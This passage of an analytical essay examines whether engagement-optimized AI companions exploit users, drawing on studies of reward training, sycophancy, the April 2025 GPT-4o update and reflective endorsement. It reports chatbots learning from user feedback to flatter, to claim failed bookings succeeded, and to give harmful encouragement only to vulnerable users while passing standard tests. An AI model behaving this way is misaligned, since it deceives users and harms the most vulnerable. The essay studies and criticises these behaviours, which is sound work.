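People with one or two fragile friendships may be in more danger. Suppose a companion takes 15 minutes a day from time with others. Someone who spends three hours a day in company loses about 8% of that time and will hardly notice, but someone whose only contact is a daily half-hour phone call with her sister loses half, and the sister may stop calling. This loss would barely change an average over all users, and a study that measured human contact only once could not detect it.

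## How optimizing for engagement can produce comfortable illusions

A company can end up selling something that is bad for its users without anyone there intending to. This can happen if the company measures how much people use the product, assumes that they use it more when it is better for them, and keeps every change that increases use. So the charge's fifth premise, that the company builds or trains the system to profit from the gap between how much it attracts users and how much it benefits them, could be true of a company with good intentions.

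### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mistake mathematically. In its example, a party host sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing she had eaten less. The host relied on revealed preference, inferring what she wanted from what she ate. To separate this mistake from greed, Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do.

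The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self wants another item whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self compares the items with whatever else she could be doing, and the model treats its preferences as her real ones. The items could be videos, posts or a chatbot's replies. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
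- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the same time.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants another.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one automatically.

Each session has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Once the reflective self has had enough, she stays only for as long as the impulsive self is hooked, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W each time. Adding the phases together gives

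expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, she does not open the app at all.

Suppose a companion's replies have v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The company then tries two changes. One ends each reply with a teasing question, which raises p. The other gives the companion a better memory, which raises q because there is more worth talking about.

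| Version | p | q | Average session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 replies | 5 |
| Teasing questions | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 replies | 2 |
| Better memory | 0 | 0.875 | 8 replies | 8 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by 60%, but one cuts the session's value by more than half and the other raises it by 60%. A company that looks only at average session length cannot tell the two changes apart.

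If the company makes the replies leave her wanting even more, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.83. At that point she stays for ten replies and gains nothing overall. If p rises further, she quits. This would puzzle the company, because its figures had been improving until then.

People may also enjoy moreish replies more, so moreishness is not always bad. If v = 2 + p in the same example, she gains most when p is about 0.55 and she stays for about six replies. Engagement is a good guide to her gain only up to that point, and the version with the longest sessions, about 14 replies, is worth nothing to her.

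Engagement and value can also diverge when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging version is not the most valuable one, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. A chatbot that spreads one useful answer over ten messages would fit the second description.

### How a platform could tell

The simplest check is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, users of the version with teasing questions would say they had wanted five replies on average but stayed for eight, while users of the version with a better memory would say they had wanted eight and stayed for eight. A company could also survey users to see whether satisfaction rises or falls when a change makes sessions longer.

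Comparing long and short sessions within the same version is less reliable. In the version with teasing questions, a session of 20 replies is worth about 5 to the user on average and a session of one reply about 1, because the long sessions are often the ones where she really had a lot to talk about. The company would see that longer sessions were better and might miss that its change had made the average session worse.

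Two other checks rely on behaviour. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the product has probably become harder to stop using. Users' responses to break reminders can also be checked, because someone who still wants to talk will continue, while someone who is merely hooked has a chance to leave. OpenAI introduced such reminders in long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025.

In the model, the reflective self knows roughly what a session is worth. This assumption is reasonable for potato chips, since people who have eaten too many usually know it, but it is a major limitation for AI companions. If a chatbot tells a woman that her weak business plan is brilliant, her reflective self is as pleased as her impulsive one. She will say in a survey that she stayed as long as she wanted and that the session was excellent. Detecting this kind of illusion requires looking at what happens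 after the conversation.

The model also leaves out habits that grow with use, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave for future work. The chatbot trials suggest that preferences do change in this way.

### From a user's reaction to the next reply

Chatbot companies can train a reward model, the program that scores replies, to predict what users will do next, such as keep chatting, click a thumbs-up or return the next day. The company then either trains the chatbot on these scores or sends whichever candidate reply scores highest. This process doesn't check whether a reply is true or helps the user unless the company adds a separate reward for that.

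Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, gave an unusually frank account of optimizing for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as engaging if the user kept chatting after it. They trained a reward model on millions of these labels. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

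They also ran a 30-day test of three reward models on new users. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and another whether both would happen. The table compares each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
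| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the other two may be equally good, but the pattern fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues fairly well. Replies chosen to keep a conversation going may have been moreish, while replies that users did not reject may have been better. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off, so the retention figures show only that more people came back.

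In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a different signal, training a Llama model partly to earn heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the heart reward had a small weight, hearts rose by 9.7% in a live test. With a larger weight, they rose by 28%, and the replies became noticeably more bubbly.

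Training on hearts also lowered the model's scores for helpfulness and safety. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. When hearts were given too much weight, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. Critics of engagement don't usually worry about a companion that says goodbye too often, but the example shows that training increases whatever behavior the signal rewards, which may not be what the company wanted.

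### Learning whom to mislead

A model usually has little information about individual paid raters, so training on their ratings favours replies that the average rater scores highly. Users tell a chatbot about themselves, so training on their feedback can favour different behaviour with different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this using other language models to simulate users and give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

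The experiments started with a chatbot that had already had safety training. Some simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them. Other simulated users asked it to book a ticket with a tool that failed without their knowledge. These users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

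Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background information, such as signs that they were gullible or overdependent on it. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the other 98%. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

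The researchers designed these vulnerable users themselves, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot in this way. It also does not show that any commercial chatbot behaves like this. But it does show that if a company trains on raw user reactions, good average results across its users don't rule out serious harm to one in 50 of them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

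OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that each of the changes looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

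Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company sided with the users and launched. By Sunday 27 April, it had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

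In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing the episode as an accident, but it admitted, among other things, that it overruled its own testers because users liked the product. The episode also supports the less sinister reading of the fifth premise, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though people rated the model highly. The case is less reassuring about problems that develop slowly. Users noticed this one over a weekend because it was so blatant, but a model only slightly more agreeable than its predecessor might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

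### What companies say they optimize

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. This again relies on revealed preference, measured by visits instead of minutes.

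OpenAI's incentives have since changed. In January 2026 it announced that it would test ads in the United States on its free and $8-a-month Go plans, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Its accompanying principles state that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", as quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. They also rule out ads near sensitive topics such as mental health, so a conversation about loneliness should not directly earn ad revenue. OpenAI later began charging advertisers by the click, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes as tying revenue to user engagement.

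OpenAI may well be keeping its promise, but outsiders cannot easily check what it rewards in training. The promise matters more now that ads can make a free user's extra hour profitable.

Companion companies seem to say less in public about what they train for, and Chai's paper is still one of the clearest statements. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) write that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, also explicitly optimized for engagement. They hypothesize that this could cause several harmful traits, but leave it to others to test. They also warn against giving users only what they want in the moment, which they compare to handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit.

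### How sycophantic current models are

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines three of the ways researchers measure sycophancy. One test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Another counts how often it agrees with the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. The third, ELEPHANT, tests for social sycophancy, the kind most relevant to AI companions, in which a model is too protective of the user's flattering self-image.

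The problem is still common. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking ten models "are you sure?" made them change 46% of their answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI systems giving personal advice approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

Exact sycophancy scores deserve some caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that phrasing an input as a question instead of a statement can change a model's score substantially. Another language model usually does the grading, often without any check that people would call the same replies sycophantic. Williams and colleagues also found that a model can do well on these tests while misleading a small group of users.

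It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from ratings, since models may already have learned some from flattery in their initial training text. The GPT-4o episode suggests that user ratings can make the problem worse, but removing them would not necessarily make a model candid.

### Regret, cancellation and warmth

Defenders of these companies can reply that customers who regret using a product may cancel, so a company that wants to keep them for years should care about that regret. OpenAI makes this argument, saying that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to stay subscribed long term. Chai's results give it some support, because the longest conversations did not bring the most people back.

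Retention is probably a better target than session length, but in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues it guarantees little. The woman in the example returns whether she expects a session to be worth 5 or slightly more than nothing. A company that watches only whether she returns has a reason to avoid making her worse off than she would be without the product, but much less reason to give her the best version.

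This check is also weakest for people with little else to do. Suppose the companion is moreish enough that someone with W = 1 just breaks even. A woman with better plans for the evening (W = 1.2) will quit, but a lonely man with W = 0.5 will stay because he still gains 5 from each session, even though the original version would have given him 7.5. The company therefore loses the customers with good alternatives first and hears few complaints from the rest. Real users may also stay out of inertia or attachment, which some people in the British trial developed even as they came to like the chatbot less.

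Another defence is that users asked for the warmth. According to Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, people missed GPT-4o so much after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company quickly brought it back. These users were not asking for the April update, which was long gone, and it would be patronizing to assume they did not know what they liked. Many people prefer a cheerful doctor to a gloomy one without being deceived.

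A reasonable test is whether someone would still like the reply if they knew what it left out. A person who enjoys a friendly tone usually would, but the customer who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that never happened would not. Most flattery falls between these cases, since some people half know that the praise is inflated and want it anyway.

Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in training. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 Nature paper titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". Kirk and colleagues saw something similar when they made a model more eager to bond with users. A company that gives people the warmth they ask for may therefore also give them unrequested agreement, and the company will not be able to tell the difference from their ratings.

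### Ratings that wait for the outcome

The most promising remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. An outcome scored −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, with the full score for the cheapest suitable option.

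When the chatbot was trained on ratings collected at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K resolution, when none did. Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate the purchase and what the customer discovered afterwards, and collected the rating only after this simulation. With these later ratings, satisfaction and the true score rose together. Exaggeration no longer earned a better rating because the simulated outcome depended on the television rather than on what the chatbot had said about it.

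Language models played most of the customers, but Liang and colleagues also ran a study with real people, who got better outcomes from the chatbot trained on delayed ratings and were more satisfied with it. The training also improved the chatbot's scores on separate tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. This is good evidence that the method works for advice that someone can check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The effects of a companion are harder to simulate, because nobody can confidently predict how a year of nightly conversations will affect a particular widower.

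A company could wait for real outcomes instead, though training would then be slow. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how recommendation systems can avoid the delay by predicting the eventual result from early signs and updating the prediction as more arrive. The paper reports that in a live test on a system with hundreds of millions of users, this worked better than using short-term signals or waiting for the full result. Long delays are therefore not a good excuse for training on the first reaction. The choice of result still matters, because a company that predicts engagement two months ahead is still optimizing for engagement.

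*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from users' later actions, such as returning goods or cancelling bookings, because politeness affects these less than it affects ratings. It is still unclear whether this works over long use. Users of AI companions also take few comparable actions. They can cancel a subscription, but they may not do so until after a year of use, if at all.

Cruder fixes have had mixed results. When Meta put a smaller weight on hearts, its chatbot kept most of its helpfulness and still received more hearts. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and began talking users out of their trips,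 which is harder to spot.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. It later said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gave no results. Companion companies could also run a similar check fairly cheaply. They could ask a random sample of users every month whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and reject any update that lengthened conversations but reduced the share who said yes. This would detect companions that are hard to stop using much better than it would detect flattery, because a man whose companion has convinced him that he is always right in quarrels with his sister may be glad of the time he spent with it.

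## What users would endorse on reflection

The charge's fourth premise is that users would not endorse their own use on reflection. A company could test this by asking its users every month whether they were glad of the time they had spent. Philosophers disagree about what reflection has to involve, and the same user can endorse their use by one account of reflection but not by another.

### One contented user

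Suppose a man in a remote village looks after his disabled mother. His friends have moved away, he can't leave the house for long, and he talks to an AI companion for two hours every night. He says he is happy with it and doesn't miss having friends.

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. The willing addict wants to act on it, and the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Theory* add that he would do whatever he had to to get the craving back if it faded. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

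The carer endorses his use of the companion by Frankfurt's test, provided he has thought about it. But the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that a willing addict acts freely yet lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. The carer would be in the same position if he could not stop after changing his mind. The test also does not depend on whether the carer's beliefs about the companion are true.

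Other philosophers ask what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. These accounts can give different answers for the carer. If he vividly understood how a language model produces its replies, he might find them dull, and his desire would fail Brandt's test. But his fully informed self could still recommend the companion to his actual self, who enjoys it and has nobody else.

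The adviser would need to know whether years of nightly use make an isolated man lonelier, and whether a volunteer could phone him instead. No trial has shown whether such use makes isolated people lonelier, so on this view nobody yet knows whether the carer would still be content if fully informed.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted, without the person noticing, to fit what they can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Suppose a man caring for his ill mother chooses a chatbot over an empty evening and says he doesn't miss his friends. His choice need not be adaptive, since he might still prefer friends to both. His claim not to miss them is more suspect. If he enjoyed company before his mother fell ill, and would want it again soon after getting help with her care, his indifference is probably adaptive.

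Martha Nussbaum goes further, arguing that people who have long gone without something important can be content with very little. She therefore judges lives against a list of central human capabilities, which includes affiliation with other people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes feminist and critical race scholars who similarly refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when inequality has shaped them. By Nussbaum's standard, the carer lacks something important even if he never comes to miss it. But this is mainly an objection to how few options he has, and taking the companion away would reduce them further.

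Railton's test comes closest to the fourth premise, which refers to calm thought with the relevant facts in view. It is also the hardest to carry out, because nobody can interview a fully informed version of a user. Researchers have to rely on rougher signs, such as whether people later regret their use, pay for help to limit it, choose differently after a break, or wish the product did not exist.

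### Paying to use less

The best studies of these signs concern social media. For *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

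That lasting drop shows that social media is habit-forming, but people may be happy to have the habit. In the other half of the experiment, which is more relevant to endorsement, Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no reward for using it. Of these participants, 89% used the tool, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they would pay $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. People who fully endorsed their use would have no reason to pay for a tool that limits it.

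Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use 31% less social media if they had no problems with self-control. These problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% estimate may depend on how the researchers introduced the tool for limiting use, since they walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. However, willingness to pay will understate the problem, because people were partly unaware of it, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022).

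These people did not reject social media altogether. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion. So the fourth premise can be true of someone's third hour on an app without being true of the first. A critic of AI companions should likewise say whether users would reject the companion or only some of the time they spend with it.

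### Wishing a product did not exist

People can also willingly use a product that they wish nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to give it up together. Some of the choices involved real money, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

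| Current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when other students are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for the whole campus to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Would pay something for the whole campus to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

Students usually said they stayed because they feared missing out. The standard measure of a product's value would count these users as better off, because it holds everyone else's use fixed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues made this point in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), which first reported the experiment.

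The last two rows differ for TikTok, since far more users would pay for a month without it on campus than would abolish it. Perhaps some wanted a rest, or wanted it gone from their campus but not everywhere. Either way, researchers should be wary of relying on one question about whether people want a product gone. But the method measures more than general dissatisfaction with technology, because only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social component.

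### The missing studies of companions

Nobody appears to have run either experiment with AI companions. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe is also less likely with companions, because people use them alone and few can feel left out for not having one. A single person might still wish that companions did not exist if they made potential partners less interested in dating, but no study has measured this.

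The closest estimates of what AI companions are worth to users are for general-purpose chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that in March 2026, Americans would need to be paid an average of $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots very highly account for most of the average. But these are payments for quitting while other people keep using chatbots, and the students also valued TikTok by that measure.

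The American trial that blocked AI assistants for two weeks is the closest evidence on what users choose after a break. Participants said they were still using AI less two weeks after the block ended, but they had mostly been using it for work.

The evidence of regret about companions comes mainly from people who went online to talk about it. Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit posts by teenagers. In 12.6% of the posts, the writers described realizing that Character.AI was affecting their lives more than they had intended, and in 11% they asked how to quit. Many writers had tried to stop and returned days or weeks later. The researchers had looked for posts about overreliance, so these percentages don't measure how common such experiences are among users in general.

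Letting people try several chatbots before choosing one brings them at least a little closer to an informed choice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) assigned participants to different chatbots and asked whether they would want the same one or another for a future task. If anything, people preferred the standard version to the more sycophantic one. These results are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point and commercial chatbots are already near that point. Neither experiment shows what people would choose after learning where the agreeable chatbot had misled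 them.

### Ratings from Claude users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compared how people rated conversations with whether those conversations might be bad for them. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They first analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three problems:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot encourages a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are conspiring.
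- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgment to the chatbot, for example by accepting its verdict that a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user lets the chatbot make or script personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message it wrote.

A single transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each distortion, which they call disempowerment potential. A smaller model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines their figures with those in Anthropic's summary of the research:

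| | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are rough. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level difference is a lot of disagreement. The rates in the last column are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

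The rates would probably be higher among people who use chatbots for company. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Among conversations with such potential, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

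Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or taken an action that was not really their own, but it stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

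Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognized action distortion from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" after a user had sent a message that Claude wrote. People who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. One sign of a false belief, however, was a compliment such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings also covered whole conversations, and people who rate them may be unusual. So the exact differences in approval mean little, but the cases are still important.

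### People who never find out

False belief is the hardest case for any test based on regret, because people have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can regret it. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that her sister is stealing from their mother, and she breaks off contact. The chatbot may have saved her mother's money if the accusation is true, but she will be just as grateful if it is false and she has cut off her sister for no reason. She is also less likely to discover the mistake, because she no longer speaks to her sister, who is best placed to correct her.

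Waiting longer before asking her would not help unless she learned the truth in the meantime. The other measures would not help either, because she has no reason to pay for limits on the chatbot or to wish it did not exist, and after a break she would probably go back to it. She passes Frankfurt's test too, since she wants to be someone who acts on such warnings. Only Brandt's and Railton's tests would detect the problem, because they require the belief to be true, and applying them means investigating the sister.

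In about 50 Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues grouped together, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. A low rate of regret therefore can't establish that a chatbot is harmless, or that it does hidden harm. A critic who suspects hidden harm needs separate evidence that the beliefs are false.

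If reward models copied users' approval, training could make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. Choosing from larger sets did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not reproduce the preference that user ratings suggested, but it did not reduce disempowering replies much either. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have been missed.

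### Sixteen AI romances

Users can express mixed feelings in an interview but not with a thumbs-up. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also annotated screenshots of important moments in their chats. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika, and others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

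Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them. One said her companion had made her better at taking her medication, and another called hers a trial run that gave her the confidence to make friends at college. But seven had broken up with their companions, and five of those went back. One woman who found she could not stay away compared it to taking drugs.

Another woman is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She called her relationship with a Character.AI chatbot "an addiction that keeps me coming back", felt guilty about it and was trying to break away. But her judgment of it was mixed, since she credited the chatbot with teaching her to handle anger and blamed it for making her worse at comforting other people.

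Regret and dependence did not always go together. A man who had turned to a companion during his exams wished he had never needed it, but he lost interest easily once the exams ended. Some regret seemed to come from other people's disapproval. One participant hid his companion from artist friends who oppose AI, and hated lying to them. His shame might disappear if his friends changed their minds, even if his use stayed the same, so a survey that counted it as regret would partly be measuring stigma.

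The interviews also include a possible adaptive preference that the companion helped to create. One woman said that, having experienced an ideal relationship with her AI companion, she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family. Unlike Elster's fox, who gives up on grapes he can't reach, she may be giving up on something she could still get. Companions had the opposite effect on other participants. One woman, whose ex-boyfriend never listened, wanted a partner who did after using the chatbot.

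Four of the 16 thought their companion might exist beyond the computer, in this life or the next. One man imagined waking up in his companion's arms after his death. If he is wrong, his approval of the relationship depends partly on a false belief, like that of the satisfied believers among Claude's users.

Chen and Hiniker's sample of sixteen people who were willing to discuss their AI romances can't show how common any of this is. The findings also depend on what participants remembered and chose to share.

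### Protests when a companion changes

Without any researcher asking, thousands of users have objected when companies changed or withdrew an AI they used. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users were so distressed that the company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. Users also campaigned against OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in 2025. Chen and Hiniker cite a study of that campaign by Lai, who found that people could experience the withdrawal of a model as a betrayal or even a death.

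These protests are some evidence against the fourth premise. Protesters had to think about what the companion meant to them and defend it in public, often to people who mocked them. Many must have wanted the attachment they had, which is what Frankfurt's test requires.

Users' protests at losing a companion don't by themselves show that they would endorse it on reflection, since people would also protest if a shop stopped selling cigarettes. Their distress may reflect deep endorsement, dependence or ordinary dislike of change, and users who felt relieved had little reason to post. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion before an update made it colder. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and left the platform. It would be better to ask such users some months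 later, once they had adjusted, whether they wanted their companions back or were glad to be free of them.

### When use changes the judge

Even when users answer calmly and honestly, the product may have changed them. Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences towards AI support. Kanwal and Tran add that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Many people who try a companion out of curiosity start with such a preference. If a researcher asks one of them a year later whether she approves of the companion, that year of use will have partly shaped her answer.

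If using an AI companion changes a user, her later approval of it may be hard to trust. Asking her before she starts would not solve this problem, because she doesn't yet know what using it is like. Parenthood raises the same difficulty. Many people who once dreaded having children are glad they had them, and people don't usually dismiss that approval on the grounds that parenthood changed them.

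If a woman's view of her AI companion changes as she uses it, how much to trust her later view depends on what changed it. Her later view deserves more trust if she has learned that talking to the companion calms her down, and less if she has come to believe without good evidence that it loves her, or has forgotten how much she used to enjoy seeing friends. Researchers could ask people whether they approve of their use before they start, after several months, and again after a break long enough for any withdrawal to pass. Approval all three times would be good evidence of endorsement, at least where no false belief was involved. If the answers differed, researchers would have to find out why before deciding which to believe.

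### Overruling people in the name of their better selves

The other main objection is that appeals to reflection can license paternalism. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can use that claim to justify bullying the actual person. A regulator who found AI romance distasteful could dismiss anything users said in its favour as uninformed, adaptive or a symptom of dependence. The risk is greatest for isolated people like the carer, because the theory of adaptive preferences makes their contentment look suspicious.

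Critics can reduce this risk by saying in advance what would persuade them that users do endorse their use. They can also treat whether someone would endorse a habit and whether to interfere with it as separate questions. Limits that people set for themselves avoid most of the problem. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used to put her phone in a drawer to stop herself texting her companion, and would have liked some help. Another hated it when his companion reminded him that it was an AI. An optional limit would help her without bothering him, but a compulsory reminder would upset him and might not help her. Allcott and colleagues discuss requiring social media apps to include such limits, which would constrain companies but leave the choice to users.

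Optional limits would not help the woman who wrongly suspects her sister, because she would never set one. Banning her from the chatbot would be hard to justify, since the same rule would apply to people whose suspicions are correct. But the chatbot could ask what her sister said when she raised the matter, and point out that it has only her side of the story. That would interfere with her very little, and it might lead her to reconsider before she stopped speaking to her sister.

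## When attracting users becomes exploiting them

Even a perfect survey of what users endorse on reflection would not settle whether a company exploits them, because users can regret a habit when nobody has wronged them and can be wronged without regretting anything. A critic who says a company exploits its users has to explain what is unfair about the advantage it takes.

### Fair prices and desperate buyers

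The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) recounts an example from John Locke. Ships' anchors normally sell for £100, but a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 because he knows the captain has to pay. Locke thought this unjust, although the captain is better off with the anchor than without it. Most philosophers accept that a deal can exploit someone who gains from it.

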